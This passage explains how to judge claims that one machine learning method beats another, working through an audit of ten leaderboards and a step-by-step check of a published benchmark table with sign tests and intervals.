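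| Row method against column method | Mean difference | Wins/ties/losses | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-InceptionTime against InceptionTime | 0.0033 | 51/21/36 | 0.049 |
| ROCKET against H-InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 51/8/49 | 0.75 |
| C4.5, m tuned against m = 0 | 0.0155 | 10/2/2 | 0.008 |
| Constructed example, B against A (points) | −1.2 | 8/1/1 | 0.15 |

The cell makes it easy to see when the mean and the count conflict, as in the last row. Neither the cell nor the order of the methods, which are sorted by mean score, depends on which other methods are in the matrix. A study that proposes a new method can print just that method's row.

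The formatting emphasises the mean difference and small p-values. Cell colour shows the mean difference, with red if the row method is ahead and blue if it is behind, and bold type marks p-values below 0.05. A reader who went by colour would see a loss for B in the last row, even though B has eight wins.

A cell also leaves out the median, the interval and the largest loss, and it doesn't show whether one task produced the whole lead. H-InceptionTime's mean gain of 0.0033 over 108 data sets adds up to 0.36, so a gain of 36 percentage points on a single data set could produce it if the other differences cancelled out. Readers need the individual scores to rule that out.

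### An audit of ten leaderboards

In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) tried to measure how often published rankings rest on an average that the other summaries don't support. Oh found the phrase "state-of-the-art" or its abbreviation in the abstracts of 29% of the papers accepted at six large AI conferences in 2025. That figure includes papers that only mention other people's state-of-the-art methods, so it is not a count of claims.

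Oh took ten leaderboard tables from seven sources and kept the top 20 models in each by mean score (14 on the forecasting benchmark, where fewer were available). For every pair of models, the one with the better mean had to pass three checks:

- Standardised difference: the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences must exceed 0.2.
- Win rate: the model must win more than 60% of tasks, with ties not counted as wins.
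- Removal: more than 20% of tasks must go before the order of the means reverses, starting with the tasks most favourable to the leader.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Fail difference | Fail win rate | Fail removal | Fail at least one | Wilcoxon p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam subjects) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% | 75% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 49% |
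| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% | 9% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% | 44% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% | 38% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% | 58% |
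| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on HELM MMLU to 75% on the forecasting benchmark TSFM-Bench with squared errors. Over all ten tables, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and data, so the difference between them comes from the error measure. Squaring gives a few very large errors more weight in the mean.

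### What the thresholds measure

Oh calls the thresholds lenient, and the first two are, but the third, the removal check, is stricter than it looks. If the differences are normally distributed, a model passes the first check with a standardised difference above 0.20, the second above about 0.25 and the third only above about 0.35. Of the 891 failing pairs, 797 failed the removal check.

Oh takes the 20% limit from robust statistics, where the breakdown point measures how much corrupted data an estimator can tolerate. A mean can tolerate none, because a single extreme value can distort it without limit. Deleting a model's best results one by one is a different operation, and the convention in robust statistics doesn't show that 20% is the right limit for it.

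Relaxing the thresholds doesn't change the overall results much. With the required win rate lowered to 50%, between 35% and 75% of pairs still fail a check, and the share is below half in five of the ten tables. Oh states in the main text that the failure rates stay above 50% in all ten tables even under the most lenient single threshold. That can't be right, since four are below 50% with the original thresholds.

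The checks also give odd results on small benchmarks. With eight tasks, each removal is 12.5% of the benchmark, so a lead fails if it disappears after one removal (12.5%) and passes if it lasts until the second (25%). If the methods differ on only one task, the standardised difference is 1/√N, which exceeds 0.2 whenever there are fewer than 25 tasks. The first check therefore fails to flag a lead that should worry a reader because it comes entirely from one task.

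This seems to have happened in the TabArena regression table, where the average standardised difference is 0.28 and 1/√13 is also 0.28. Oh averaged root mean squared errors that were each in the units of their own data set's target, so the data set with the largest numbers dominates the mean. The official TabArena leaderboard avoids this problem by ranking models by Elo ratings, as in chess. The failures in that row are therefore evidence against averaging errors in different units, but not against TabArena's published ranking.

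None of Oh's three checks accounts for sampling error, so a comparison that passes them still needs an interval. On the speech benchmark, 54% of pairs passed all three, but only 9% differed significantly by the Wilcoxon test, which has little power with eight data sets. On TSFM-Bench with squared errors, 65% of pairs differed significantly but only 25% passed, so many pairs with a significant difference failed at least one check. The 72 tasks in TSFM-Bench are 18 data sets at four forecasting horizons each, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence there.

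### Is failing one check in three a fair measure?

Oh considers the objection that users only want the model with the best average. Oh accepts that the average helps to find good models but denies that it justifies a claim of general superiority. Someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its average over 57 subjects may get a model that is weak at chemistry. This reply is convincing for users who care about particular subjects, but someone who will use a model equally on all 57 does want the highest average, even if the lead comes from ten of them.

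More tasks aren't expected to improve any of these three measures, because each one describes the distribution of the differences, and a larger sample estimates that distribution more precisely without changing it. More tasks do narrow the interval for the mean, which the audit didn't examine. Oh instead answers the objection that more tasks would solve the problem by saying that tasks within a benchmark resemble each other, and that on HELM MMLU the failure rate was no lower with all 57 subjects (39%) than with samples of seven (30%).

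Oh answers the objection that researchers already know all this by arguing that knowing it has not changed how they write. Bold claims help a paper get published, and no conference penalises claims that exceed the evidence. Authors who hedge when others don't are at a disadvantage, so Oh wants conferences to set the rule for everyone. The model is medicine, where journals adopted a shared checklist for reporting trials (CONSORT) and a scheme for grading the quality of evidence (GRADE).

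The combined failure rate is a poor measure of how many claims are wrong. Oh compared pairs of models on leaderboards and did not check what any paper had claimed about them. Most of those pairs were not competing for first place. On HELM MMLU, the rate was 53% among the top 10 models, 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60, which is consistent with close competitors failing most often. The more properties an auditor requires, the more pairs will lack at least one, even if a paper never claimed that property. For example, a paper that claims only the best average doesn't need a 60% win rate.

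Oh similarly presents the checks as a way to make hidden assumptions visible, not as conditions for publication. On that reading, the 52% means that for about half of these pairs, a reader told only which model had the better mean would probably assume something false about the rest of the results. The three separate rates are more useful than the combined one because each corresponds to a particular claim.

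### The removal check on the running examples

In the C4.5 data, the 14 differences add up to +0.217. Removing the largest gain, on lymphography, leaves +0.154, and removing rheum and cmc as well leaves +0.074. After the next four (primary tumor, wine, breast cancer wisconsin and voting), the total is +0.005, and removing an eighth, liver disorders, brings it to −0.002. Eight of the 14 tasks, or 57%, must therefore be removed to make the mean negative. This is the smallest number possible, because the mean has the same sign as the total and the largest gains were removed first. B also passes the other two checks, with a standardised difference of 0.76 and a win rate of 71%.

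In the ten-task example, A has the better mean but fails all three checks. Its standardised difference is 0.18, it wins only one of the ten tasks, and removing that task reverses the order. On this evidence, A is still the better choice for someone who runs all ten tasks equally often. Whether one task should decide the comparison depends on whether such collapses will happen in use.

Large benchmarks can look fragile under this check. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examined platforms that rank chatbots by votes on pairs of answers, and found that dropping as little as 0.003% of the votes could change the leader. But the check removes the most favourable data, so it doesn't test whether a lead is due to chance. If B leads by a tenth of a standard deviation over 10,000 tasks with normally distributed differences, its lead is ten standard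 errors from zero, yet removing B's best 4.5% of tasks would still reverse it.

It helps to ask how clear the reversal is. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) counted a reversal only when the two models' confidence intervals separated in the new order. With this requirement, a reversal took 13 times as many changes to the data on average, but several leaderboards still changed within the limit of 5% of the data.

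### Checking a published table

Many tables come without any statistical test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that a missing test does not mean all the reported differences are noise. Readers have to check the differences themselves, and they can do most of this by hand. The example here is Yu and colleagues' table for FML-bench-Lite, where CAR has the highest mean improvement (0.167) and The AI Scientist-v2 has 0.160.

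1. Recompute the count for the two methods of interest. CAR is ahead of The AI Scientist-v2 on five of the eight tasks, level on one and behind on two. CAR's published win rate of 75.0% over all rivals means 36 wins in 48 pairings, but those pairings reuse the same eight CAR scores and are not 48 independent results.

2. Run a sign test. Leave out the ties and compare the losses with this table, which uses exact two-sided p-values.

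| Tasks without a tie | Most losses with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 0 |
| 9 to 11 | 1 |
| 12 to 14 | 2 |
| 15 or 16 | 3 |
| 17 to 19 | 4 |
| 20 to 22 | 5 |
| 23 or 24 | 6 |

   With seven untied tasks, CAR could not afford any losses, and it has two (p = 0.45).

3. Look for one dominating task. Multiply the mean difference by the number of tasks to get the total, then subtract the largest gain. CAR's total lead is 0.058, of which the task PrivacyMeter contributes 0.060. Without that task, The AI Scientist-v2 has the higher mean by a hair. The largest loss deserves the same attention: without DomainBed-CM, CAR's mean lead would grow from 0.007 to 0.018.

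4. Find out what the error figures describe. The figure of ±0.202 beside CAR's mean is the standard deviation of its scores across tasks, not the uncertainty of its lead. A t interval for the mean paired difference runs from about −0.024 to +0.039. The figures beside single tasks come from three runs each, and on DomainBed-CM they are so large (±0.097 and ±0.182) that the loss of 0.067 there could easily be noise.

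5. Compare the wording with the evidence.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Higher mean, no interval or test | "had the higher average on these tasks" |
| Interval for the mean difference above zero | "scores higher on average on tasks of this kind" |
| Sign test significant | "wins more often than it loses on tasks of this kind" |
| 90% interval inside a margin set in advance | "the averages are practically equal" |
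| Interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin | "the results do not show which is better" |

A claim about "tasks of this kind" needs support beyond the p-value. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the language model benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning the developers used material that was easy to get. For such a benchmark, "on these tasks" is safer wording.

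Oh recommends using phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art", and reporting win rates and effect sizes alongside them, because readers may take even a modest phrase as a claim of superiority. Oh also suggests that authors shouldn't say a method "significantly outperforms" its rivals if it does worse on many tasks. That is too strict if they state what they tested, since a method can lose on 40% of tasks and still have a significantly higher mean.

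Shchur and colleagues consider a model on their leaderboard clearly better than all its competitors only if the interval for its win rate against each of them lies above 50%. They report no clear winner between the two models below the top one, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, and add that either could come second with a different set of tasks.

Yu and colleagues are also fairly careful. They write that CAR has the highest win rate and mean among the AI methods tested, that the top means are close, and that two tasks dominate them. On their second benchmark, BioXArena, CAR has six wins and three losses against The AI Scientist-v2 (p = 0.51), and a single task, on cancer survival, again accounts for more than the whole lead in the mean. They add in a footnote that the organisers have since rebuilt six of the ten tasks, so those scores will change. The two tables show that CAR had the higher average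 on both benchmarks, but they are not yet enough to conclude that it would on new tasks.
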